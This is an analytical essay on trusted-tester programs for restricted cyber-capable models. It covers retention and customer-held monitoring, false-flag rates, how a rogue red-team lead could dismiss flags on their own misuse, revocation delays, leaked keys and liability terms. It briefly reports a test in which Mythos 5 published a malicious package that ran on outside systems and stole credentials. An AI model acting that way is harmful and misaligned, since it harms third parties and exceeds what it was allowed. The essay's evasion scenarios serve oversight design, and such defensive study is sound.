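From June 9, 2026, Anthropic kept prompts and answers from Mythos-class models for 30 days, including for customers who previously had zero data retention. This class includes Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. The Cyber Verification Program requires retention for everyone enrolled, whichever model they use.

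By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. Each access creates an entry in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged the data or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

A 30-day retention period would have covered the unauthorized use of Mythos in April, which became public after two weeks. It would have been too short for the January test that reached real systems, which Anthropic discovered in August from old transcripts. A 30-day limit works only if the automated systems flag the important conversations within that period.

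### The objection from banks, hospitals and law firms

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models under these terms, because letting Anthropic store proprietary data would break privacy frameworks and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. This overstates the GDPR's restrictions, since the law lets a vendor hold personal data for a customer if their contract meets certain conditions. But the practical burden is real, as companies told Anthropic that they had to notify all their customers and update contracts for each new vendor with access to their data.

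The companies also objected to who would read the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports, all subject to tight rules about who may see them. The companies mostly accepted that a person should check a flag, but wanted that person to be one of their own employees, who already had the training and clearance. This isn't unreasonable, since banks have monitored their own staff for insider risk for years.

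### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1, 2026, after working on it with more than 100 customers. For the bank, it would work like this:

1. The bank sets up storage in its own cloud account and decides who may open it.
2. It encrypts the storage with a key that it controls.
3. When a tester uses the model, the service saves the prompt and answer there. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.
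4. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic, meaning the most recent stretch of it. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials.
5. If they find a worrying pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The bank can collect it from its storage or feed it into the system where its security team sees other alerts.
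6. The bank's staff investigate, using the conversations in their own storage.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes one supporter, Wells Fargo security chief Munish Kumar Sharma: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

The bank's key prevents Anthropic's employees from reading the conversations, but the bank must let Anthropic's monitoring software decrypt them because the software has to read them. If the bank withdrew the key, the monitoring would presumably stop working. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain whether the bank would then also lose access to the model.

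A customer also has to believe that only software reads the data. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, proposes stronger guarantees than a promise, including confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's operator can't inspect. The hardware signs a statement identifying the program that is running. Tetali acknowledges open problems with software updates, incidents and appeals.

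EFS isn't yet generally available. Pogorelec reported on November 25 that it had entered public beta on Anthropic's platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. Anthropic had aimed for broad availability in the fall, but in early December its guide to the Cyber Verification Program still described general availability as a future event.

#### Exemptions, and the problem with Bedrock

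While EFS is being finished, Anthropic gives eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An organization with such an exemption for Fable or Mythos can also use every model in the Cyber Verification Program without data retention, as long as the work is internal.

This exemption is hard to justify for the higher tiers, where monitoring is the main remaining safeguard. A red team with an exemption but without EFS has access to the full capability, and nobody outside the company can link its requests over time. Exempt organizations are probably large and well known, but that also makes their credentials attractive to thieves.

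On Bedrock, Anthropic admits only the exempt organizations, because Bedrock doesn't support human review of flags and these organizations don't need it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" model that keeps staff away from customers' data, which probably explains the lack of human review.

EFS should resolve this, since the customer's own staff review the flags. On Bedrock, AWS would run the monitoring and keep all the data within its systems. Anthropic plans to let Bedrock customers with EFS apply once the system is available.

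Bedrock enforces retention settings well. If a project with zero retention switched on sends a request to a model that requires retention, AWS blocks the request and returns an error.

### When the misuser receives the flags

EFS suits cases where the partner is the victim of the misuse. If someone steals the bank's key, or a rogue employee in the mortgage department misuses the model, the bank's security team wants to know and has every reason to act. But at many partners, the people with Red Team Access work in the security team, so flags about their use go to their own team.

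Suppose the head of the bank's red team uses the model to break into a competitor's systems. Monitoring detects this and creates a Safety Case. The head or a subordinate marks it "authorized test" and closes it. Red teams constantly set off alerts like this, so nobody is surprised. A colleague who sees only the Safety Case can't read the prompts in it and may not have permission to open the stored conversations.

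Anthropic might never learn about flagged misuse. In its announcement, the company promises that flags go directly to the customer and that no Anthropic employee has to review them, but it doesn't specify whether it also gets a copy. One customer quoted there says they discussed "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", so there may be exceptions.

OpenAI previewed its equivalent, Private Safety Processing, in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act. OpenAI could notice that a bank keeps producing severe alerts, or that three customers produced the same kind in one week. It can't read the content unless the customer chooses to share it, and a label such as "exploit development, high severity" doesn't distinguish misuse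 from a red team's routine work.

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who argues that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. This is acceptable if the customer is honest and competent, but not if the head of the customer's red team is the one misusing the model, because that person would then be responsible for the investigation.

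#### Four remedies

The bank could keep a tamper-evident log, which makes later changes visible. A common method is a hash chain. Each entry gets a short code calculated from its own content and the code of the previous entry:

code of entry n = H(content of entry n, code of entry n − 1),

where H is a function whose output changes completely if the input changes at all. If the head deletes or edits an old entry, every later code stops matching. The head could recalculate the whole chain, so the bank should send the latest code to someone outside the team every hour. That could be Anthropic, because the code doesn't reveal the conversations. The log then proves that someone altered the record, though it can't restore what was there.

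The log must also cover changes to the logging itself. On AWS in June, for example, changes to the data-retention setting for Fable 5 appeared in a different stream of the activity log from ordinary Bedrock events, so a security team watching only the usual stream would have missed them (InfoQ, 2026).

The easiest remedy is to send every serious flag to a second recipient, such as the bank's internal auditors or legal department. This recipient must be able to open the conversations and must not report to the head of security. At a firm that serves clients, the company officer who signed off on the service could receive the flags too. A five-person testing firm may have nobody independent enough, in which case the second recipient has to be outside the firm.

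Flags could also go to the developer if the partner doesn't resolve them in time. For example, Anthropic might receive a flag's category and severity after three days and ask the partner for an explanation. This would catch neglect, but a head of the red team who was misusing the model could avoid it by closing the case on the first day. Closing a serious case should therefore require two people, who give the developer their reason in writing.

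Finally, an outside auditor could sample closed cases, read the conversations on the bank's premises and check each against the written permission for the test. The auditor would need to come before the bank deletes the data. An annual visit would miss most unflagged conversations if the bank deletes them after a month. The bank should keep flagged conversations until the next audit.

None of these measures works well if the partner organization as a whole is dishonest. A testing firm set up by a foreign intelligence service would supply its own second recipient, and possibly its own auditor. Only review by the developer, or by an auditor the developer chooses, has much chance of detecting misuse in that case.

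EFS offers customer storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options, so Anthropic could give a red team the first two while keeping the right to have a person examine serious flags. Wells Fargo might refuse those terms, but a two-year-old testing firm with no regulated data would have a weaker case for doing so. Developers could reasonably decide whether to grant fully automated review based on how well the partner can police itself.

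### How many flags are false

Most flags will be false because abuse is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a program handles one million sessions, of which ten are abusive, and that its detector catches 95% of abusive sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. Reviewers would then receive about 1,000 false flags and nine or ten true ones.

| | Abusive | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 | 999,990 |
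| Share flagged | 95% | 0.1% |
| Flags | 9 or 10 | About 1,000 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred indicates real misuse, although the detector is rarely wrong about any given session. At half an hour per flag, the reviews would take one person about 500 hours, or a quarter of a working year. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may also dismiss the next flag, which could come from the thief's session.

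These numbers support the banks' position as well as Anthropic's. If Anthropic's staff reviewed every flag, about 99% of the conversations they read would be innocent customers' confidential work. A bank's own reviewer can also clear many flags faster by checking the calendar of approved tests.

A second automated check would greatly reduce the number of false alarms. If it kept 95% of the real flags and only 1% of the false ones, reviewers would face about nine real cases and ten false alarms. That assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two models reading the same malware report may well misjudge it in the same way. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to have a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

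Misuse is also easier to detect when each session can be attributed to an individual user. Suppose the million sessions come from 20,000 users with 50 sessions each, and one thief is responsible for all ten abusive sessions. An honest user would get 0.05 false flags on average. If false flags occur at random, the chance that an honest user gets three or more is about 1 in 50,000, so reviewing everyone with at least three flags would identify the thief and, on average, less than one innocent person. This rule would not work if all users shared a single account.

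False flags fall more often on some users than on others. A malware analyst, for example, might trigger three in a morning. A careful attacker can spread the work over ten stolen accounts, so the detector has to link accounts as well as sessions. This may be harder under EFS if each customer's data is stored separately, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify whether the monitoring compares activity across customers.

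A smaller program has fewer false flags to review, but each flag is no more likely to be real. At the same rates, 10,000 sessions would produce about ten false flags, with about a 90% chance of producing no real ones. One person could review those flags in a day, so the program could have two people check every flag and could also review a few unflagged sessions at random to see what the detector misses.

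Misuse is easier to detect when testers have approval for only a narrow purpose. A general detector for cyberattacks works badly on a red team, whose legitimate work consists of attacks. If it flagged 30% of legitimate sessions, 10,000 such sessions would produce 3,000 false alarms. But if a water utility has approval to test only its own control systems, the detector can look for any target that isn't on the utility's list. If this check caught 95% of the abuse and wrongly flagged one legitimate session in 100,000, then in a million sessions, about ten of them abusive, it would produce about ten false flags, and roughly half of all flags would be real. The people responsible for the utility's systems should write the list, because a head of the red team who controls it can add a competitor's servers.

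## Suspending and revoking access

When flagged misuse is confirmed, someone has to stop it by revoking access, which means withdrawing access that the developer has already granted. A suspension is a temporary revocation, usually while someone investigates. Whoever orders either one has to decide how much access to withdraw, because withdrawing too little can leave a thief with another way in and withdrawing too much cuts off defenders who have done nothing wrong.

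### Five levels of revocation

| What is withdrawn | Who can order it | How | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | The user, the partner's administrator or the developer | End the session, which forces a new login | Any agent running in that session |
| One credential | The partner's administrator or the developer | Delete the API key, or close the rule that issues tokens | Every script that uses the same key |
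| One person | The partner's administrator, or the developer if it approves named users | Disable the company login and remove the person from the workspace or role | The person's unfinished work, and perhaps their agents |
| One partner | The developer, or the partner itself | Turn the program off for the partner's organization and its cloud accounts | All the partner's work with the model, including work for clients |
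| The whole program | The developer or a government | Disable the model, or restore normal safeguards for everyone | Defensive work at every partner |

Ending a session works well against a thief who copied only the session token, because logging in again requires the hardware key. It does little against a dishonest employee who has the key and can log in again.

To withdraw one person's access, the bank's administrator has to find and close every route that person could use, sometimes in a fixed order. If the bank dismisses a tester, it can disable the company login within minutes, but the tester may have copied an API key or may still be able to edit the code repository whose automated jobs receive tokens. According to Anthropic's *Archive Service Account*, an administrator can't shut down a service account while an active rule still issues tokens for it, so the administrator must close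 the rule first. Closing the rule also erases its list of workspaces, which an investigator may want, so it is worth copying the list beforehand. These steps need organization-wide administrator rights, so the bank should have someone with those rights on call at night.

Anthropic's approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), ties each approval to a single organization ID. A company with several organizations therefore has several approvals, and revoking one leaves the others active.

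Partners can lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct when access is withdrawn at the program level. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after a US government order in June 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA lost access to Mythos while Cisco kept an earlier preview.

### Why access can outlast the decision

An API key is quick to revoke. The service checks the key against its own list at every request, so once an administrator deletes the key, the next request should fail.

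Many short-lived tokens carry a signed statement of who they belong to and when they expire, so the service can check the signature without consulting a central list. This is efficient, but it leaves no list entry to delete to revoke a token. Anthropic's federation tokens have the same limitation. According to Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule*, when an administrator closes a rule, the service immediately stops issuing tokens under it, but existing tokens work until they expire.

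An administrator can set a token lifetime longer than the default hour, but Anthropic also limits the lifetime to twice the time left on the identity statement the program presented. By default, that statement can last no more than an hour, according to Anthropic's *WIF reference*, so a token can remain valid for up to about two hours after its rule ends, unless the bank has changed that default.

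OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* sets a maximum token lifetime of one hour. Each request must also pass the usual checks on the project, service account and network address, so removing the service account's permissions should block requests even if the token hasn't expired.

When a partner uses a client certificate to obtain these tokens, OpenAI doesn't check whether the authority that issued the certificate has since revoked it. If a thief copies the bank's certificate and private key, reporting the theft to that authority is therefore not enough. The bank also has to change its settings at OpenAI, or the thief may be able to collect a new token every hour until the certificate expires.

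Cloud hosts can further delay revocation. When Claude connects to a customer's systems, it presents tokens that last ten minutes and that nobody can revoke. Anthropic warns that cloud providers cache the keys that verify these tokens and may accept a token slightly past its expiry. An agent could therefore keep its access to the bank's files for some minutes after the bank disconnects it. Anthropic also tells partners that access to the Mythos model itself starts on cloud hosts about five business days after approval, but its guide gives no figure for how quickly a withdrawal takes effect there.

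#### Sending a signal when trust ends

Disabling a tester's company login doesn't necessarily end a session the tester has already opened with the developer, because the developer may not learn of the change until the next login.

A standard now exists for passing on this news. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define messages that one system sends to another when it no longer trusts a session, covering both people and software. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the standard, known as CAEP, that September. For the bank, it would work like this:

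1. The bank disables the tester's login.
2. The bank's identity system sends the developer a signed message that it has revoked the session.
3. The developer checks the signature, finds the session and ends it.

Other messages report that a user's credentials have changed or that a laptop no longer meets security rules. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets out the minimum features products need to exchange all three kinds of message.

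CAEP would suit trusted-tester programs well, because the partner usually learns before the developer that a tester has left or lost a laptop. Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides to workload identity don't mention CAEP. The developer would also need a way to cancel a session when it receives a CAEP message, because the message doesn't by itself revoke a token that the service accepts without looking it up.

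### How long the misuse lasts

The time for which an outsider can use stolen access has three parts:

exposure time = detection + decision + propagation.

The delay between a theft and full revocation has three parts: detection, which lasts until someone notices the theft; decision, which lasts until someone with the authority orders the revocation; and propagation, which lasts until every system has applied it. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) shortens only propagation, which is probably the shortest part in most cases.

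A credential's expiry date caps the total. If a thief steals a credential with lifetime L at a random moment, the time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to L, so the average is L/2. If the bank would cut the thief off after a time T that is shorter than L, the average exposure falls to

T − T²/(2L).

The table compares credentials when nobody notices the theft and when the bank cuts off access two days after it.

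| Credential | Longest exposure | Average, nobody notices | Average, cut off after two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day key | 7 days | 3.5 days | 1.7 days |
| One-day token | 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| One-hour token | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

A faster response helps a lot with the seven-day key, but a response that takes two days doesn't help with the one-hour token, which has already expired. An API key that an administrator can delete instantly is better than a one-hour token only if the bank detects the theft and acts within minutes, and few organizations are that fast.

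Thieves who stole METR's API key spent about $600,000 of its credits over three weeks. A key that expired after seven days, if stolen at a random moment, would have worked for another 3.5 days on average, a sixth of the three weeks. At a steady rate of spending, METR would have lost about $100,000.

Assuming that a key leaks at a random moment sometimes underestimates the exposure. A developer who pastes a new key into public code on its first day exposes it for nearly the full week.

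The cap also no longer applies if the thief can obtain new credentials. Anthropic's software requests a fresh token about two minutes before the old one expires, and malware on the bank's server could use each new one as it arrives. An approved tester who keeps lending access to a friend creates the same problem. In both cases, the exposure lasts until someone finds and removes the source, however quickly each token expires.

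### The Sora and xAI leaks

On November 26, 2024, artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video model, opened it to the public to protest what they considered exploitation of their unpaid work. According to Digital Trends, a Hugging Face page used the testers' authentication tokens to let anyone generate clips. The page stayed up for about three hours. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* dates the shutdown to Wednesday morning, but *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) had already reported it on Tuesday afternoon.

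Detection was easy because the artists published an open letter. By contrast, the group that quietly used Mythos in April 2026 did so for two weeks before its access became public. OpenAI told Goldman that it had "temporarily paused user access" while it investigated. The program included hundreds of artists, and the pause seems to have covered testers who had nothing to do with the protest. Pausing everyone for a while was a reasonable way to stop access quickly for a video model, but it would do much more harm if the testers were securing hospitals.

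Digital Trends wasn't sure whether OpenAI or Hugging Face had cut off access. The difference matters because taking down a web page doesn't cancel the tokens it uses.

In 2025, an employee of the AI company xAI published an API key in code on GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private models, some of them unreleased. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, warned the employee on March 2. The key still worked 59 days later, on April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. xAI told GitGuardian to use its bug bounty program, and within hours the code was gone from GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity didn't report when the key itself stopped working.

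GitGuardian had detected the leak and sent a warning, so most of the known exposure resulted from a failure to act on the warning. It had gone to the person who made the mistake rather than to a team responsible for responding. A key with a seven-day lifetime would have expired by March 9 even if everyone had ignored the warning.

A second leak followed on July 13, when a US government employee published a script containing another xAI key, which gave access to at least 52 models. The script soon disappeared from GitHub, but the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity published its article the next day, so anyone who had copied it could still use it. Neither article reports that a criminal did so, and xAI hadn't restricted these models as hazardous. A trusted-tester program that left leaked keys active could give outsiders access to hazardous models.

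### What the contracts allow

OpenAI may take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services or business. This includes suspending or ending a customer's access to Trusted Access for Cyber without a refund. The clause doesn't require a breach, advance notice or an explanation. It also lets OpenAI take milder steps, such as asking for more documents or attaching new conditions.

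Anthropic's guide to its Cyber Verification Program also refers to sole discretion, but ties it to a reason. Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. The option to narrow access is useful because it lets Anthropic move a partner to a lower tier without removing it.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its general contract for business customers, are more specific. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that there is a risk to the service, that the customer is breaking certain rules, or that the law forbids the service. It may also suspend a customer for a reason unrelated to safety, namely that providing the service would become materially more expensive. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the problem is fixed. It generally has to give 30 days' notice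 before terminating the contract, but this protects customers less than it appears to, because a suspension can start at once and has no maximum length.

Anthropic's Console also suspends partners automatically when they exceed their limit of approved users, even if nobody suspects misuse. Because administrators count towards the limit, a bank at its limit of 75 users could lock out its whole red team by appointing one more administrator during an incident. Refusing to add the extra person would enforce the same limit with less damage.

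#### The partner's duty to report

Partners often have the first evidence of a problem, so both companies require them to report it. OpenAI requires immediate notice of theft and of a customer's own staff using the model for an unapproved purpose. Anthropic's commercial terms are narrower. They require prompt notice if a customer believes its account has been compromised, which in the usual sense doesn't include misuse by an approved tester.

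The developer's right to suspend access can give partners a reason to delay the reports they are required to make. A bank that reports a rogue tester to OpenAI gives OpenAI grounds to cut off the entire bank without a refund. The bank's lawyers may therefore prefer to investigate for a week first, which adds a week to the exposure time. Developers could make delay less attractive by promising that if a partner reports quickly and cooperates, they will normally revoke only as much access as needed to stop the misuse. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's terms include such a promise.

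### Can defenders rely on a tool that may vanish?

Companies have reason to worry about losing access without warning. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at the company Belo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). The suspension email didn't specify which rule Belo had broken, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, apparently because the suspension was a false positive. Belo was an ordinary customer, not a tester, but a hospital using a restricted model to contain a ransomware attack could suffer far more from 15 hours without it. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also warn that previews are temporary and may not suit production use.

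A developer needs to be able to cut off a partner quickly, because anyone who steals access in the higher tiers gets nearly the full capability. Advance notice would also give a dishonest partner time to copy whatever it wanted. But the developer can still give its reasons immediately afterwards. It could name the rule and the affected account without revealing how it detected the activity, so that an honest partner could start looking for a stolen key.

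The response should be proportionate to the strength of the evidence. When fewer than one flag in a hundred is real, as in the earlier example, automatically ending each flagged session would be a nuisance, but suspending the whole partner each time would make the program useless. As an intermediate response, a developer could move a suspected red team down to Defense Access. Its stricter safeguards would deny a thief most of the benefit while letting the partner continue its incident response.

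Partners also need a fast appeal. Anthropic lets banned users appeal and members of a paused organization request a review, but it promises only to answer as soon as it can. Its commercial terms allow 45 days for informal talks before arbitration, which is too slow during an attack, although a customer can ask a court for an urgent order.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but that isn't the error rate for all bans, because most banned users never appealed. The figures also cover all of Anthropic's users, many of whom have little in common with a vetted bank. A program with a few hundred partners could have a person review every suspension the same day, and developers should commit to that in the contract.

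A bank can join more than one developer's program to protect itself if one company makes a mistake, much as Belo's chief executive concluded after the suspension. This wouldn't help against a government order that applied to all the developers.

### What nobody can take back

Revoking access stops future requests but doesn't remove outputs that testers already have. Anthropic's commercial terms give customers ownership of outputs and don't require them to delete those outputs when the contract ends. A former partner can therefore keep a working exploit, though laws on its use still apply. Similarly, the clips that strangers made with Sora stayed on social media after the page they used went down.

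Knowledge of a vulnerability spreads further than an exploit file. Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic began to let Mythos users share threat information with others who might have the same weaknesses. This was sensible, because a flaw in shared software also affects companies outside the program. But it means that organizations Anthropic never admitted and can't cut off may know about an unpatched flaw, and that knowledge becomes harmless only once people have installed a patch.

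Testers also remember what they learned. Someone who has spent six months watching a model combine small flaws into a serious attack can try the same approach by hand or with a weaker model.

Contracts could deal with part of this by requiring a departing partner to list its unpatched findings, report them to whoever maintains the software, and delete any exploits it no longer needs. The developer would mostly have to trust that the partner had deleted them. It could compare the list of findings with its own logs, but if it keeps those for only 30 days, it could check little more than the partner's last month of work.

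## Liability terms and what they cover

Revoking a partner's access doesn't undo a past attack. Suppose a thief uses a key stolen from a partner bank to have the model write an exploit, then shuts down a hospital's computers with it, costing the hospital $50 million. The contract between the bank and the developer settles how they split the loss between them, but it doesn't bind the hospital, which never signed it.

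### The terms that decide who pays

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | A promise that a statement is true | The bank warrants that its application is accurate |
| Material breach | A violation serious enough to let the other side end the contract | The bank hides the fact that an outside firm runs its red team |
| Indemnity | A promise to cover specified losses of the other party | The hospital sues the developer, and the bank pays |
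| Limit on liability | A ceiling (or "cap") on what one party can owe the other | The bank owes at most a year's fees |
| Exclusion | A kind of loss or event that a term leaves out | Neither side pays for the other's lost profits |
| Insurance | An outside company's promise to pay, in return for a premium | The bank's insurer pays part of the hospital's claim |

An indemnity is worth much less to the developer if the liability cap applies to it. With a $100,000 cap, a bank that agreed to cover a hospital's $50 million claim against the developer would owe only $100,000.

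### OpenAI's addendum, clause by clause

OpenAI's addendum for Trusted Access for Cyber, as it stood in August 2026, has six main clauses.

The first clause covers the application form. The bank warrants that its answers are correct "in all respects", so an honest mistake breaks the warranty. The employee who submits the form certifies only that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after reasonable checks. The clause requires the bank to report "material changes", but it also says that failing to correct any changed answer is a material breach. On a literal reading, a bank that replaces its contact person and forgets to tell OpenAI is in material breach. OpenAI is unlikely to act on that alone, but it could later use the lapse as a reason to end the contract.

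Such a breach is also a breach of the bank's general contract. Under the May 2025 version of its standard Services Agreement, OpenAI can end the contract if a customer doesn't fix a material breach within 30 days of written notice. Any unpaid minimum spending commitment then falls due immediately. In theory, the bank could therefore lose the AI service its whole staff uses because of an outdated answer about a ten-person red team.

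The second and third clauses define approved uses and cyber abuse, which matters because the indemnity depends on a violation. The fourth makes the bank responsible for everything done with its approved credentials, with no exception for theft. The fifth gives OpenAI its broad right to suspend access and reserves its right to sue.

The sixth clause is an indemnity that requires the bank to cover whatever OpenAI has to pay a third party, including lawyers' fees, because of "any use" of the credentials that violates the addendum. OpenAI doesn't have to show that the bank was careless. The clause probably covers use by a thief too, although the bank could argue that a thief can't violate a contract they never signed.

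The clause has no exception for OpenAI's own mistakes. If the bank reported the key stolen on Monday and OpenAI left it active until Friday, the bank would apparently still have to pay for an attack made with it on Thursday. An arbitrator might refuse to enforce the clause in such a case.

The same clause removes the ordinary limits on the customer's liability but leaves OpenAI's in place. The Services Agreement already exempts indemnities from the cap, so the bank would owe the full amount of the hospital's claim against OpenAI even without the addendum. The addendum adds unlimited liability for OpenAI's own losses, such as the cost of investigating the theft, which the cap would otherwise have limited to a year's payments.

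#### The exception for government bodies

The indemnity doesn't apply to a government entity that can't legally accept it. US federal agencies generally can't promise open-ended payments, because the Anti-Deficiency Act bars them from committing money that Congress hasn't provided. It is less clear whether an exempt agency also keeps the ordinary limits on its liability, because OpenAI removes those limits in a separate sentence that contains no exception.

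Contractors get no exemption, so a small security firm that protects a county's network could take on unlimited liability that the county itself may be unable to accept.

### How the standard limits compare

| Contract | Most the customer owes | Most the developer owes | Main exceptions to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Services Agreement | Payments in the past 12 months | The same | Indemnities, gross negligence, willful misconduct |
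| OpenAI, cyber addendum | No limit | As in the Services Agreement | As above, for OpenAI |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | Fees paid in the past 12 months | The same | Indemnities |
| Anthropic, previews and betas | As in the commercial terms | $1,000, or 12 months' fees if lower | No duty to indemnify the customer |

Caps based on fees can fall to zero in programs that give access away. A Glasswing partner that used only Anthropic's free credits may have paid nothing, which would make the ordinary cap zero for both sides. Anthropic's agreement for firms that promote its products avoids this with a fixed cap of $50,000, again with exceptions for indemnities.

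The indemnity that Anthropic's standard terms require from customers is narrower than OpenAI's. It covers claims over the customer's inputs and over use by the customer or its Users that breaks certain rules. Users are the customer's own customers and end users, so a thief using the customer's account probably isn't one. Anthropic makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, but if it sued a customer for breaching that duty, the liability cap would apply. The indemnity is also reduced to the extent that Anthropic's own breach or violation of the law caused the claim.

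The developers promise customers very little in return. Their indemnities mainly cover intellectual property claims, such as a claim that the model copied someone's code. Neither company's standard indemnity would protect the bank if the hospital sued it over an exploit. Anthropic also accepts no liability for losses from a suspension, so a hospital that lost access during a ransomware attack would bear its own losses.

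Previews come with even less protection. The $1,000 limit in Anthropic's Service Specific Terms applies to anything in "pre-release, beta, preview or similar trial form", which seems to include Claude Mythos Preview unless its partners negotiated better terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude previews and early-access services from its indemnities, and its Services Agreement disclaims all liability for beta services. One of the restricted models is named "gpt-5.5-cyber-preview" in OpenAI's API.

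Anthropic's customers get much the same liability terms when they buy through a cloud host. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces Anthropic's August 2025 terms for Bedrock, which have the same cap and indemnities. The seller is Anthropic, not Amazon. Anthropic's 2024 terms for Google Cloud had the same cap. OpenAI's addendum also applies on Bedrock, but it attaches to a separate agreement for that service.

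#### Texts that aren't public

These general terms may not govern a dispute over a restricted model. Anthropic now reserves the right to add program terms, which it shows to applicants before they get access. It doesn't appear to publish those terms or the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum that firms accept before serving clients. These documents could raise or remove the cap on the customer's liability. The agreements with Glasswing's launch partners and with evaluators such as Irregular, and the enterprise contracts that large customers negotiate with OpenAI, aren't public either.

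Outsiders may not learn much from disputes either, because both companies send them to private arbitration.

### Why the hospital may recover nothing

OpenAI's indemnity protects OpenAI. For it to help the hospital even indirectly, all of the following have to happen:

1. The hospital discovers that the attacker used an AI model.
2. Someone traces the exploit to OpenAI's service and the bank's key.
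3. The hospital brings a claim against OpenAI, and OpenAI has to pay.
4. OpenAI demands the money from the bank.
5. The bank has enough to pay.

If the hospital stops at the first step, no one owes anything. The hospital could also sue the bank directly for failing to protect the key, but the indemnity would not apply to that claim.

Tracing the harm to its source is often the hardest part. After the summer's failed tests, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler pointed out that the party responsible for the harm held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an unrelated event. For example, Mythos 5 put a package containing harmful code in a public code registry, and the code ran on 15 outside systems. The model also used the package to steal a security company's credentials and get further into that company's systems. A victim who examined the package would have seen an upload from an unfamiliar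 account, probably with no sign that an AI developer's test was behind it.

#### Claims against the outsider

The thief has no contract with anyone, but the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. The act also lets victims sue, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. The hospital could sue over the attack, and the developer could sue over the use of its service. The group that used Mythos to build websites may have done little direct damage, but the cost of investigating an intrusion can count toward the $5,000. Britain's Computer Misuse Act creates similar offenses.

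The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is less useful against an approved tester who misuses the model. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to access information don't exceed their authorized access under the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A tester who asks the model about a competitor's systems has therefore probably only broken a contract, though breaking into those systems would be a crime.

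In practice, many attackers are anonymous, abroad or poor. A judgment for $50 million against a 19-year-old on Discord wouldn't reopen the hospital.

#### Claims against the developer

A liability cap in the bank's contract doesn't bind the hospital, so the hospital can try to sue the developer for negligence. It would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused the loss. The developer would reply that a criminal chose to carry out the attack. But courts sometimes hold companies responsible for crimes they should have foreseen, and a developer that restricts a model because criminals might use it would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

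A negligence claim against the developer would still be difficult. Many US courts don't allow such claims between strangers for purely financial losses, so a hospital whose patients were injured would have a stronger case than one that only lost revenue. The developer could also point to its vetting, filters and monitoring as evidence of reasonable care. How courts would weigh these arguments for a restricted AI model is unsettled.

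The developer is more exposed to liability when its own test causes the harm. In the Irregular incidents, the harm didn't come through a thief or a customer. An indemnity like the one in OpenAI's addendum wouldn't help the developer, because no customer had misused a credential. Anthropic and Irregular may have agreed privately on how to share such losses.

### How a cap changes a partner's incentives

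Liability can also prevent losses, if it makes precautions worth paying for. Suppose a partner can spend $200,000 a year on managed laptops and better monitoring, which would cut the yearly chance of a $50 million loss from 2% to 0.5%. The partner's expected saving is

(0.02 − 0.005) × the amount it would have to pay.

| Partner's position | Most it would pay | Expected saving | Worth $200,000 to the partner? |
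|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, and enough money to pay | $50 million | $750,000 | Yes |
| Liability capped at $1 million | $1 million | $15,000 | No |
| No cap, but only $5 million to lose | $5 million | $75,000 | No |

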